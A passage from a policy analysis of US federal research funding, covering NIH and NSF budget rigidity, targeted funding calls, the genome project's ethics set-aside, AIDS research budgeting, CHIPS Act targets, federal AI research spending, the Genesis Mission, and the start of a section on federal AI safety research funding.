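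When money is short, managers may protect unsolicited research, which scientists propose themselves, by cutting their own priorities. In 2016 NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, received a 6.7 percent budget increase, including $100 million that Congress had reserved for research on antibiotic resistance. The institute still warned that it might cut its own initiatives by up to 10 percent to sustain unsolicited grants. It planned no such cuts to unsolicited or continuing grants.

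Congress often protects existing spending levels too. In its report on the 2026 spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee directed NSF to spend at least as much as in 2024 on quantum science, the social sciences and two observatories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). When the overall budget is flat, each of these minimums leaves managers less money for anything new.

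Ballreich and colleagues tested whether NIH spending on diseases follows the harm they cause. They measured harm in disability-adjusted life-years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. In 2019, harm explained 29 percent of the variation in funding across diseases. Adding harm and health care costs to a model that already included 2008 funding raised the share explained only from 88 to 89 percent. Changes in harm were barely correlated with changes in funding (0.08). A comparison of 29 diseases going back to 1996 gave similar results.

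The 88 percent figure overstates how rigid the portfolio is. Funding differs so much between diseases that AIDS research, with billions of dollars, would stay far ahead of eating disorder research, with about $10 million, even if AIDS funding fell by a fifth and eating disorder funding doubled. After inflation, spending on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias rose from $530 million to $2,398 million, and spending on leukemia, tuberculosis and self-harm research more than doubled. But dementia received almost $1.9 billion of the roughly $2.2 billion gained by all 46 diseases, and combined funding for the other 45 grew by about 1 percent in eleven years.

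Some stability is reasonable, because a discovery about one disease often helps with another and a laboratory takes years to build. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that scientific opportunity explains all of it, since the diseases most promising to study are unlikely to stay the same for decades. They suspect that people who have invested their careers in a disease, inside NIH and at universities, help keep its funding in place. In the 1990s, Congress ordered a review of how NIH divides its money because of similar concerns. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (2024) indicates that the review did not bring funding much closer to the burden of disease.

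A recent change in how grants are funded has made existing commitments less important. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has increasingly committed a grant's full budget at the start, according to NIH's *Inside Extramural* (2026), which uses up money that would have started other grants. Jeremy Berg, a former NIH official, counted about 2,300 new NIH grants at one point in 2026, half as many as a year earlier (Riddle 2026, Texas Public Radio). Once the change is complete, though, managers should be free to assign more of each year's budget, because fewer old grants will need payments.

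The other change is cancellation. Ginexi (2026) told a House committee in *Ginexi Written Testimony* that NIH had terminated or suspended at least 5,468 grants by April 2026. Ginexi, a program officer at NIH for 22 years and a critic of the administration, also warned that a proposed OMB rule would let political appointees end any grant without cause. Cancelling grants is a quick way to end an agency's commitments to a subject, but the agency still needs proposals to start research on another.

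### Calls for proposals on a named topic

An agency can ask for research on a particular subject. NIH does this with requests for applications, which name a topic and reserve a sum for it. Strategic plans usually leave both the topic and the sum open. Even when NIH issues a request, scientists still have to apply.

Myers, an economist at Harvard, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. The sample was 453 requests from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each, according to teaching slides on Policy Commons. Myers measured how closely each request matched a scientist's earlier work, then estimated how that match and the money offered affected the scientist's decision to apply. The model also accounts for competition, since a request offering more money attracts more applicants and lowers everyone's chance of winning.

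Scientists responded to money, but much more to how close a funding call was to their existing work. Being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as large an effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Even scientists at the 80th percentile were therefore far less likely to apply than those already working on the topic.

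According to the working paper's abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), persuading a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took a four-fold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year. Myers describes a change of that size as qualitatively small. These figures imply that an agency would have to offer about $1.3 million a year for a modest change of subject by a scientist who would otherwise pursue their usual research for about $330,000.

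An agency can avoid most of this cost if enough scientists already work close to the topic. The early nanotechnology program could draw on many chemists and materials scientists who already studied matter at a small scale. When a subject has few specialists, the agency has to pay much more to attract people from other fields, or accept applicants who describe their existing work in the call's terms. For the same reason, agencies would have struggled to expand research on the human side of climate change quickly, even if they had wanted to.

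Myers's results for NIH as a whole do not support the usual objection that targeted calls fund weaker science because reviewers must choose from fewer applicants. The 2018 abstract reports that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked quite similar at current levels. In the published version, Myers found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, who could more than make up for the extra cost. Because NIH spends most of its money in other ways, these results give little idea of what would happen if it, or a smaller agency with fewer applicants, ran much larger calls on unfamiliar subjects.

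A call also funds research only until its grants end. The scientists must then win ordinary grants or wait for another call. An institute may cut back its own initiatives even in a year when its budget grows, as NIAID's plan for 2016 shows.

### A guaranteed share: the ethics of the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, was the first large federal science program to reserve part of its budget for studying its own consequences. James Watson, who led the project at NIH, announced the idea in 1988 in answer to a reporter's question at a press conference. According to *Self-Critical Federal Science*, he made the decision on his own and set the share at 3 to 5 percent. The money went to grants for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Early topics included genetic discrimination by insurers and employers,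 privacy, and the history of eugenics.

*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces NIH's funding for this research. NIH's genome center spent $1.57 million on it in fiscal 1990, about 3 percent of the center's budget, and raised the share to 5 percent in 1991. In 1993 Congress wrote "not less than 5 percent" into law. By the end of fiscal 1999 NIH had spent more than $58 million on the program. Yearly spending was about $22 million in 2020 and, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), $23.5 million in 2023. In May 2026 NHGRI staff proposed renewing the program's calls for applications with only minor changes (NHGRI, *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research*, 2026).

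The Energy Department, NIH's partner in the project, began its own 3 percent share after Senator Al Gore complained at a 1989 hearing that it had none. The 1993 law required NIH's share but not the department's. The department had spent $18.2 million on its program by 1999 and later ended it. The legal minimum probably helped NIH's program survive. But genetics was also much closer to NIH's mission, so the department might have dropped the work even with a legal minimum.

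The minimum soon became the normal amount. From 2018 to 2021, ethics research received between 5.1 and 5.4 percent of the money NHGRI gave to outside researchers. Dolan and colleagues describe the law as requiring 5 percent of the center's budget, but the institute now calculates the share from its grants to outside researchers, excluding its own laboratories and administration. A set-aside therefore has to define both the share and the total it applies to.

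Watson could reserve the money fairly easily because he was starting a new project, so no existing laboratory had to give up a grant. The 10 percent minimum for nanotechnology safety research, proposed seven years after that program began, would have required taking money from work already under way.

The law guaranteed the amount of money but did not protect the independence of the people who advised on how to use it. Until 1996, a working group of outside experts helped choose subjects and could develop its own policy proposals. Early that year Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioral genetics, and its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. An outside review recommended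 moving broad policy questions to a committee under the health secretary, and the remaining members resigned. The advisory groups that followed mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities within the institute.

Critics doubted from the start that a program paid for by genome scientists could challenge them. Some called the share an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson paid to protect the science. Andrews reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. Others feared that the money would draw ethicists away from more pressing problems in medicine. Their objection is to the fixed share, since the law reserves 5 percent of genome money for ethics whatever the state of genetics or the needs of other fields.

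The record is better than Watson's reported remark suggests. Dolan and colleagues credit the research with influencing the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which protects people from some uses of their genetic data, and with supplying evidence in the Supreme Court case that ended patents on natural human genes. They also note that an evaluation in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical or economic studies among the grants. They suspect that many funded projects were designed to help recruit the public into genome research, and they call for a new review of the portfolio to check. If they are right, some of the money has helped genome scientists do their work instead of examining its effects. All three work in the field and benefit from its funding, so their favorable account of its influence should be read with some caution, but they have less reason to exaggerate this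 weakness.

### A plan with its own budget: AIDS research

Unlike the nanotechnology coordinating office, the Office of AIDS Research has power over money, because a 1993 law gave AIDS a separate budget inside NIH. The director must write a plan for all of NIH's AIDS research and send a budget estimate directly to the President, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 2017 Trans-NIH AIDS By-Pass Budget Estimate*.

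The office then divides the money among NIH's institutes. COSSA, an association of social science organizations, reported in June 2014 that officials coded each institute's AIDS budget to the plan and did not use a formula to set the amounts. They could move up to 3 percent of the AIDS budget between institutes during the year, which would be about $99 million today. Each year they also reviewed AIDS grants that were about to expire or compete for renewal, and decided which no longer deserved AIDS money. The office had recently used this process to start an initiative on curing the disease.

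Until 2015 the size of the AIDS budget depended on a less formal agreement, made by Congress and NIH in the early 1990s, that AIDS research should grow in step with NIH's whole budget. This gave it about 10 percent, or $3 billion in 2015. Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research* reports that the need to spend this money led some institutes to stretch the definition of AIDS research and others to relax their quality standards. Some scientists did not know that their grants came out of the AIDS budget. An institute that overstated its AIDS research was spending AIDS money on other work, whereas an agency that overstates its nanotechnology spending only makes a table misleading.

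In August 2015 NIH published new AIDS research priorities, with vaccines and better treatments near the top and research not directly related to HIV near the bottom. NIH's *Update on the Office of AIDS Research* explains that the priorities determined whether a project should receive AIDS money, not whether it was good science. The office then applied them to 832 outside grants due for renewal in fiscal 2016 and rated 242 (29 percent) low priority, mostly basic virology and immunology and work on other infections. Science's article puts the share at about 20 percent. The low-priority grants cost $65 million, or 16 percent of the money under review. Among NIH's own AIDS projects, 26 of 56 were low priority.

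NIH planned to pool the $65 million and have institutes compete for it under the new priorities. Scientists with low-priority grants could still apply for other NIH money, though competition for it might be tougher. The review would therefore redirect AIDS money without necessarily ending the low-priority projects, and the rest of NIH's budget would fund any that continued.

The sum was small, about 2 percent of AIDS spending, because the office could act only when grants came up for renewal. *Science* estimated that if the same proportion of later grants were low priority, the total could exceed $400 million over several years. Even with a separate budget, a plan and an office to enforce it, NIH expected to need several years to redirect about a seventh of the money.

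NIH dropped the 10 percent convention at the same time. Congress had left out its usual instruction to maintain it, and some members and patient groups were asking why AIDS received so much more than diseases that killed more people. Collins, by then director of NIH, said the argument for a fixed share was "not a defensible one". He did not change the separate budget, since only Congress could do that.

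AIDS research kept its existing money but lost its claim to a share of NIH's growth. Its share of NIH's spending fell from 10.0 percent in 2008 to 7.7 percent in 2019, according to Ballreich and colleagues. NASTAD (2025), an association of state AIDS officials, puts the share at about 7 percent in 2025, when the AIDS budget was $3.29 billion. A 10 percent share would have been $4.8 billion, so the convention would now be worth roughly $1.5 billion a year, though Congress might have given NIH smaller increases if so much of them had gone to one disease.

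The separate budget did not stop the President from requesting cuts to AIDS research. His 2026 request would have cut it by 42 percent, almost the same as the cut to NIH as a whole, but Congress kept it at $3.29 billion. For 2027 he has asked for $2.69 billion, 18 percent less. The 2027 request would also move money between subjects within the AIDS budget. Spending on putting known treatments and prevention into practice would rise from $258 million in 2025 to $460 million, while spending on developing new ones and related work would fall from $1,424 million to $884 million.

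At the NIH Office of AIDS Research, the published plan matters less than the office's control of the money. On August 20, 2026, the office released its *Fiscal Year 2027 NIH HIV/AIDS Professional Judgment Budget* (2026), which gives its view of where more money could help. The document came more than four months after the President's request, too late to influence it. It describes the strategic plan for fiscal 2026 to 2030 as "upcoming," though almost eleven months of fiscal 2026 had already passed and NIH had been running a $3.29 billion AIDS budget without that plan.

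### Targets without money: the CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $11.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2023, rising to $18.9 billion in 2027. The table compares those targets, in millions of dollars, with the President's requests and with what Congress provided. The 2026 appropriation comes from COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), and the other figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

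| Fiscal year | Authorized | Requested | Appropriated | Appropriated as a share of authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11,897 | 10,492 | 8,837 | 74% |
| 2024 | 15,647 | 11,315 | 9,060 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16,707 | 10,183 | 9,060 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17,832 | 3,903 | 8,750 | 49% |

Over the four years, Congress fell about $26 billion short of its own targets. The 2023 row leaves out about $1 billion in supplemental money, which would raise that year's share to 83 percent. The act may have helped NSF get this extra money, which came months after it passed. Congress did not repeat it, and NSF's total fell by 8 percent the next year. The 2025 row includes $234 million for construction that the President cancelled.

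President Biden, who signed the act, never requested the full amounts either. His requests fell from 88 percent of the target for 2023 to 61 percent for 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*, his 2024 request for NSF, the Energy Department's Office of Science and the National Institute of Standards and Technology was more than $5 billion below the act's targets. Lawmakers who write authorizations can set a goal without cutting anything to pay for it, but OMB and the appropriations subcommittees cannot.

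The targets did not determine priorities within NSF's budget either. For 2024 the act authorized $3,350 million, or 21 percent of NSF's authorized total, for the Directorate for Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships, which helps turn research into products. The directorate received $618 million, or 7 percent of NSF's actual budget. Congress could have kept the act's proportions even with a smaller total.

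Earlier laws had much the same result. In 2002 Congress authorized NSF budgets rising to $9.8 billion in 2007. NSF received 96 percent of the authorized amount in 2003, the first year, but only 60 percent, or $5.9 billion, in 2007. The America COMPETES Acts of 2007 and 2010 set more modest targets, and Congress came closer to them, providing 93 percent in 2008 and 83 percent in 2013. Each time, the gap widened because authorized amounts rose faster than appropriations. After inflation, Congress gave NSF only $195 million more in 2025 than in 2003, despite four laws intended to increase its budget substantially.

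Advocates can still use an authorization as an official figure to compare budgets against, as the Federation of American Scientists does. But an authorization does not protect a program the President wants to cut. For fiscal 2027, the act's last year, Congress authorized $14.7 billion for the National Science Foundation's main research account, but the agency's budget request includes $3.4 billion for it.

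## Have national AI plans changed federal spending on AI research?

National AI plans have changed how agencies count AI research more clearly than how much they spend on it. Agencies expected to spend $4.2 billion on AI research in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026 the President requested $2.8 billion, a third less, and officials later presented that request as support for the White House's AI Action Plan. The Genesis Mission, a newer program to speed up science with AI, does affect funding. Its lead agency runs its own grant competition, but most of the money seems to come from existing research budgets.

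### The plans

The Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council published the first *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* in October 2016. Its seven strategies included long-term basic research, better ways for people and AI systems to work together, and safety. The first Trump administration added an eighth in 2019, on partnerships with universities and companies, and the Biden administration added a ninth in 2023, on international cooperation. Like the nanotechnology strategies, these plans named subjects and let each agency decide how much to spend on them.

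*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, deals largely with regulation, data centers and exports. For research, the White House promised a new strategic plan that would give priority to interpretability (working out why an AI system behaves as it does), control and robustness. Fifteen months later, the strategic plan had apparently not come out. Releases from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy between July and late October 2026 include a science report, a Genesis Mission announcement and a summit fact sheet, but no AI research plan. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the office still owed an AI plan, presumably this one.

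The priorities memo for fiscal 2027 carried more weight because the director of OMB signed it. AI and quantum computing came first on its list, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). But OMB and OSTP sent it in late September 2025, about a month later than usual and after agencies normally give OMB their draft budget requests. Any effect on the fiscal 2027 budget would have had to come mostly through OMB's review of those drafts.

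### How AI became a budget category

No published series tracks federal AI spending under a single definition from the first plan to the present. In 2016 the White House estimated that agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. NITRD, the federal computing research program, first reported AI as a separate category in its September 2019 supplement to the fiscal 2020 budget. That count covered only civilian agencies, which requested just under $1 billion.

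NITRD explains that the accounting follows the strategies in the 2019 plan, and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires agencies to keep reporting consistently. The 2019 plan's one definite result was therefore a new heading in the budget tables. The nanotechnology plans likewise changed that program's categories.

The latest figures are in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement*, published in May 2026. Agencies report research that is mainly about AI, and they estimate how much of the research that belongs mainly to other categories, such as robotics or data management, also advances AI. The table gives both in millions of dollars.

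| | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mainly about AI | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI work within other categories | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| All AI research | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |
| All AI research outside the Defense Department | 3,105.7 | 3,336.8 | 2,186.7 |
| All computing research | 11,218.1 | 11,631.1 | 7,832.1 |
| Research mainly about AI, as a share of computing research | 19.9% | 20.3% | 23.4% |
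| All AI research, as a share of computing research | 34.9% | 36.0% | 36.0% |

Federal funding for civilian AI research in 2024 was about three times the fiscal 2020 request. Some of that growth is certainly real, because NSF and its partners have set up a network of AI research institutes since 2020. But NIH reported two-fifths of the 2024 civilian total, and it doesn't seem to count its AI projects individually.

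According to its figures, AI made up 42.6 percent of NIH's computing research in 2024, in 2025 and in the 2026 request. AI's share was also the same in all three years within individual categories, at 40.3 percent of data management research and 24.3 percent of spending on high-end computing facilities. NIH would be unlikely to get identical percentages three years in a row if it classified each year's grants separately.

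NIH probably worked out these proportions once and then applied them to each year's budget. If so, its AI figure changes only when its computing budget does, and can't show whether NIH has come to favor AI. The computing figure is also uncertain, because the President's science advisers found in 2010 that most of NIH's largest "computing" awards appeared to contain no computing research.

AI research spending rose by $280 million, or 7 percent, from 2024 to 2025, although Congress kept research funding level that year. The Energy Department, including its nuclear weapons agency, accounted for $178 million of the rise. Other computing research fell by about 4 percent, excluding an unusually large $416 million wireless entry at a Commerce Department agency, so agencies were probably redirecting money to AI. The Action Plan can't have caused this shift, because Congress settled the 2025 budget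 four months before the plan came out. The 2023 plan might have contributed, as might the general excitement about AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the figures don't show how much either did.

### Why the two shares disagree

In the 2026 request, research mainly about AI rises from 20.3 to 23.4 percent of all computing research. When AI work in other categories is included, the share is 36.0 percent in both years, so the rise doesn't by itself show that AI became a higher priority as budgets fell.

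The two measures give different results because the request would have cut the two kinds of AI research by very different amounts. Funding for research mainly about AI would have fallen by 22 percent, compared with 33 percent for computing research as a whole. Funding for AI work within other categories would have fallen by 46 percent. Together, the two would have fallen by 33 percent, the same as the rest of the computing budget.

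NIH, NSF and the health agency ARPA-H account for $751 million of the $845 million fall in AI work within other categories. Much of this work is in large programs for medical data, computing facilities and software, which the request would have cut heavily. The next table shows each agency's total for both kinds of AI research, in millions of dollars, and AI's share of the agency's computing research.

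| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | AI share, 2025 | AI share, 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 | 45.4% | 61.8% |
| Defense | 806 | 855 | 636 | 24.5% | 20.9% |
| Energy | 468 | 646 | 531 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| Others | 543 | 536 | 391 | 37.9% | 56.3% |
| All agencies | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 | 36.0% | 36.0% |

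The overall share is steady, but different agencies made opposite decisions. NSF made AI a much higher priority, though it would still have cut AI funding. Its research mainly about AI would have lost 25 percent, while the rest of its computing research would have lost 70 percent.

The Defense Department's request moved the other way. Its research agency, DARPA, proposed 8 percent more for computing research overall in 2026, but 25 percent less for AI and 37 percent more for electronics. Some of the electronics money may pay for chips that run AI systems, but DARPA reports no AI work outside the AI category, so that money would not be counted as AI spending.

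The wider measure is the better test of whether the request favored AI, because an agency that ends AI work inside a medical data program does less AI research, whatever heading that work was under. NIH's fixed percentages weaken this measure, but leaving NIH out hardly changes it, with AI's share going from 33.8 to 34.1 percent. If the wireless entry is left out instead, AI's share falls slightly, from 37.4 to 36.2 percent.

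The Congressional Research Service calculated that the 2026 request for all federal research and development was $181.4 billion, 6 percent below the 2025 estimate of $192.2 billion. AI's share of the total would have fallen from 2.2 percent to 1.6 percent.

By NSF's own account, the 2026 request raised its AI funding by 3 percent, according to a summary of news coverage in Briefly's *AI and quantum science take centre stage under Trump*. In the interagency count, NSF's AI research falls by 42 percent from 2025, or by 37 percent from 2024. NSF may define AI differently in the two places. Advocates and critics of the request could each cite an official figure.

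### The official explanation

The executive summary of NITRD's 2026 report presents the $2.8 billion request as support for the priorities in the Action Plan. But the President sent the request to Congress on May 2, 2025, and the plan came out in July, so the request could not have been based on the finished plan. Officials who prepared it may have known roughly what the plan would contain, since President Trump had ordered the plan in January. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter for the same request cites an existing policy, the January 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI.

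Officials therefore probably added the connection to the Action Plan while writing the report, a year after the amounts were final. They also cited other later documents, such as a presidential memorandum of December 2025 in the section on wireless research. The amounts were set before the plan, so the report's citation of it doesn't show that the plan influenced them.

The report also gives two reasons why the figures for most categories fall from 2025 to 2026. The first is that agencies usually end up spending more on high-priority fields than the President requested, because researchers submit more proposals in those fields and agencies fund more. The second is that agencies are looking for efficiencies and savings.

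The first reason has some support, since agencies reported spending 16 percent more on nanotechnology safety in 2008 than the President had requested. But to explain the whole fall in AI research, agencies would have to spend 48 percent more than the request. A surplus of good proposals can also raise spending only if it leads managers to take funds from other subjects or Congress to provide more.

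The pattern of the cuts fits a simpler explanation, that computing research would have shrunk along with the agencies that fund it. Under the President's request, computing research would have fallen by 41 percent at NIH and 57 percent at NSF, close to the proposed cuts to each agency's whole budget. These two agencies account for 62 percent of the total fall in computing research. The request included no computing research at all for the Environmental Protection Agency or for NIOSH, the workplace safety institute, and a habit of underestimating final spending wouldn't explain a request of zero. Electronics research, which is also computing research and presumably also attracts many proposals, would have grown by 18 percent.

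The second reason is more accurate, because the request did reflect a decision to spend less. But the report contains no evidence that agencies could do the same AI research for a third less money, so "efficiency" here seems to mean mainly a smaller budget.

### Fiscal 2026 and 2027

Congress kept the main research agencies' 2026 budgets close to 2025 levels and, as with nanotechnology, didn't vote on a total for AI. If each agency spent the same share of its budget on AI as in 2025, and one-time money from 2025 did not recur, agencies would have about $4.1 billion for AI research in 2026. That is roughly $1.3 billion more than the President requested, and the difference would come from Congress's decisions about agencies' overall budgets.

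Agencies may not spend the money in the usual way. At a House hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and "very large discrepancies" between planned spending and actual allocations for 2026 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Kratsios said he wasn't aware of the details. The next interagency count should show how much AI research NSF paid for, if the agency reports it consistently.

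The 2027 request is the first that agencies and OMB completed after the Action Plan and the memo that put AI first. It would be the natural test of both documents, but its interagency total will probably not appear until 2027, if the program keeps to its recent schedule. The evidence so far is mixed. Kratsios told the House committee that total federal research funding was set to decline in 2027, but the Defense Department has designated a large sum for AI that year through Genesis.

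### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. Administration officials compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*). The mission had no defined budget at the time, but its lead agency, the Energy Department, had its own laboratories, supercomputers and research funds.

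Weeks later, in December, the department announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at its national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In March 2026 it invited applications for another $293 million (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). It received more than 5,000 applications and chose 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

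Researchers responded to this call far more readily than Myers's estimates for NIH would suggest. The call covered 26 broad challenges, and many scientists already do calculations or handle large datasets to which they could add AI. These scientists would have had to change their usual work only a little, and some may have proposed projects they were already planning.

On July 22, 2026, Kratsios raised the total to "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The announcement does not break the total down by agency or year. The table lists the amounts that agencies stated for their own parts, taken from AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) and Skinner (2026).

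| Agency | Amount | Purpose or period |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| Defense | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 |
| NSF | $400 million | 20 automated laboratories, over four years |
| NSF | $83 million | Data centers and planning grants |
| NSF | $100 million | A call for AI datasets, with proposals due in November 2026 |
| Energy | Over $250 million | The first 278 projects |
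| NASA | Over $100 million | The next few years |

These come to about $2.4 billion, just under half of the headline figure. NIH and other agencies may account for much of the rest. NIH announced work on six challenges, but Skinner gives no amount for it. The headline figure may also include earlier awards, such as those from December.

If AIP's figures are right, the Energy Department's 278 awards total roughly $300 million, or about $1 million each. AIP reports that the largest award, for AI in nuclear energy, is $60 million over three years and about one-fifth of the total. Skinner's description of the awards as sharing up to $5 billion would then be wrong. If most of the awards also run for about three years, they add up to some $100 million a year, compared with the $646 million that the department expected to spend on AI research in 2025.

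### How much of the $5 billion is new?

Very little of the headline figure seems to be new money. Kratsios told the House committee that the funds would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. The Energy Department's share came from its existing budget. More than a quarter of the total is Defense Department money for fiscal 2027, which Congress had not yet provided in July, when AIP reported that lawmakers had made little public progress on the year's spending bills.

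Some of the total is probably existing spending under a new label. The White House counts datasets and research facilities as agency contributions, along with grants. NSF's acting head described the foundation's part as building on "longstanding investments in AI research", computing infrastructure and automated experiments. The award for automated laboratories appears to be new, though, and a researcher could check by seeing whether the same teams already had NSF money for similar work.

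The strongest sign of redirection is also at NSF. According to UIDP, an association of universities and companies, members of Congress at the July hearing cited a *Nature* article alleging that officials were shifting about $1.5 billion of the foundation's funds to White House initiatives such as Genesis. Kratsios replied that the White House does not decide which individual NSF proposals get funding, and he referred questions about allocations to the foundation. His reply didn't address the allegation, which was about moving money between programs rather than choosing individual grants.

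If the allegation is accurate, the shift amounts to about 17 percent of the $8.75 billion that Congress gave NSF for 2026. No AI strategic plan has shifted nearly that much. OMB can influence spending during the year because agencies need its approval, called apportionment, before they can use their appropriations. The White House can therefore move money to a subject it cares enough about without waiting for the next budget, though the committees that provided the funds for something else may object.

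Genesis mainly funds projects that use AI to study nuclear reactors, diseases or materials, whereas the 2016, 2019 and 2023 plans focused mainly on improving and understanding AI, including its safety. The interagency count would include much of the Genesis money as AI research, so the total could rise while research on AI itself shrinks. The two kinds of research may be competing directly for money at NSF, which funds a large part of the country's academic computer science.

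### The October initiatives

On October 8, 2026, the administration announced further programs in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). The programs totaled $6 billion, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026), and included AI for research, computing facilities, faster doctoral training and experiments with peer review.

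Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion of this as computing credits and AI tools for Genesis, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. In July, the Energy Department had already announced more than $800 million in partner support, which Department of Energy (2026) describes as a mix of computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. The October pledges may include some of the July support.

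The companies' contributions are the part of the recent announcements most likely to come on top of federal budgets. But a credit is worth its stated value only to a laboratory that would otherwise have bought the same service, and it can't be used to pay a graduate student. Nvidia's pledge averages $200 million a year over five years.

The public part of the October package is therefore at most $3.6 billion. It includes a $100 million Energy Department fellowship for four-year doctorates that combine AI with science or engineering. How much of the rest is new depends on whether agencies are counting money they already committed in July, and on what Congress provides for 2027.

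### The $32 billion target

Official advisers and senators have called for far more federal spending on AI research. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, recommended in its 2021 final report that the government double civilian AI research funding every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, endorsed reaching $32 billion a year as soon as possible.

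Actual spending fell behind this path almost immediately. The table compares the commission's target with civilian AI research spending in the interagency count, using the wider definition. Figures are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Civilian AI research | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual) | 8 | 3.1 | 39% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 16 | 3.3 | 21% |
| 2026 (request) | 32 | 2.2 | 7% |

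If Congress's budgets left AI's share unchanged, civilian agencies might have roughly $3.3 billion for AI research in 2026, about a tenth of the target. Adding the whole $5 billion for Genesis would bring the total to about a quarter of the target, but that would count defense money as civilian and several years' money as one year's.

The senators' $32 billion target for AI was out of proportion to the budgets that would have had to supply it. It equaled about a sixth of all federal research and development money in 2025 and more than three times NSF's entire budget. Because research gets a fairly constant share of discretionary spending, appropriators would have had to cut other sciences deeply or find money outside research. The senators proposed the goal without naming the programs that would pay for it, much as the CHIPS and Science Act had done for NSF a little earlier.

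The pace of the proposed increases would have been another obstacle. The commission wanted AI funding to double every year, while NIH's budget took five years to double between 1998 and 2003. Agencies can quickly sign large contracts for computing power, but they can't train researchers or find good projects that fast.

Supporters of the target argued, reasonably, that companies would leave some important research undone. SCSP, a think tank that grew out of the commission, noted in 2024 that rich American firms such as OpenAI and Google dominated AI, while China's government was increasing research spending and subsidizing computing power. Officials now draw a different conclusion from industry's strength. According to NITRD, federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments", which could justify a smaller budget if agencies concentrated on subjects that companies neglect.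 The 2026 request shows no sign of a general shift toward those subjects, because its largest cuts to AI research were at agencies whose overall budgets were also cut.

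## How much federal AI money goes to safety research?

No agency publishes how much federal AI money goes to safety research. The best evidence covers only the National Science Foundation, whose computing directorate spent 10 to 15 percent of its AI grant money on "trustworthy AI" between fiscal 2018 and 2022. That category includes fairness and privacy as well as interpretability and robustness (working reliably in unfamiliar conditions or under attack). Safety and alignment research, narrower work on making AI systems behave as intended and avoid serious harm, probably received less than 8 percent.

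Federal programs specifically for AI safety research now total perhaps $33 million a year, under 1 percent of federal AI research spending. The AI Action Plan's call for work on interpretability, control and robustness has produced one new program, AI Forge, which had apparently made no awards fifteen months after the plan came out.

### What the official tables leave out

The yearly crosscut of computing research describes safety work but doesn't show how much agencies spend on it. NITRD lists six areas of focus within its AI category, including the security and resilience of AI systems. Agencies working in that area aim to strengthen "interpretability, controllability, and steerability", counter cyberattacks that use AI, and protect models from tampering. The budget tables give each agency's total for AI but don't divide it among the six areas.

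Some safety research may fall outside the AI category. The cybersecurity category emphasizes secure AI, and the category for networked machines, such as industrial control systems, includes "assured autonomy". The agencies' estimates of AI work in these categories do not show how much of it concerns safety.

Unlike nanotechnology risk research, AI safety has no line of its own in the crosscut, which leaves auditors without a total to check.

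### Reading the grants

The best attempt to fill this gap is *Trust Issues*, a portfolio analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization. Its analysts searched NSF's public database for grants from the computing directorate, which funds most of the foundation's AI research, using broad terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" to miss as little as possible. The search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of which were not about AI.

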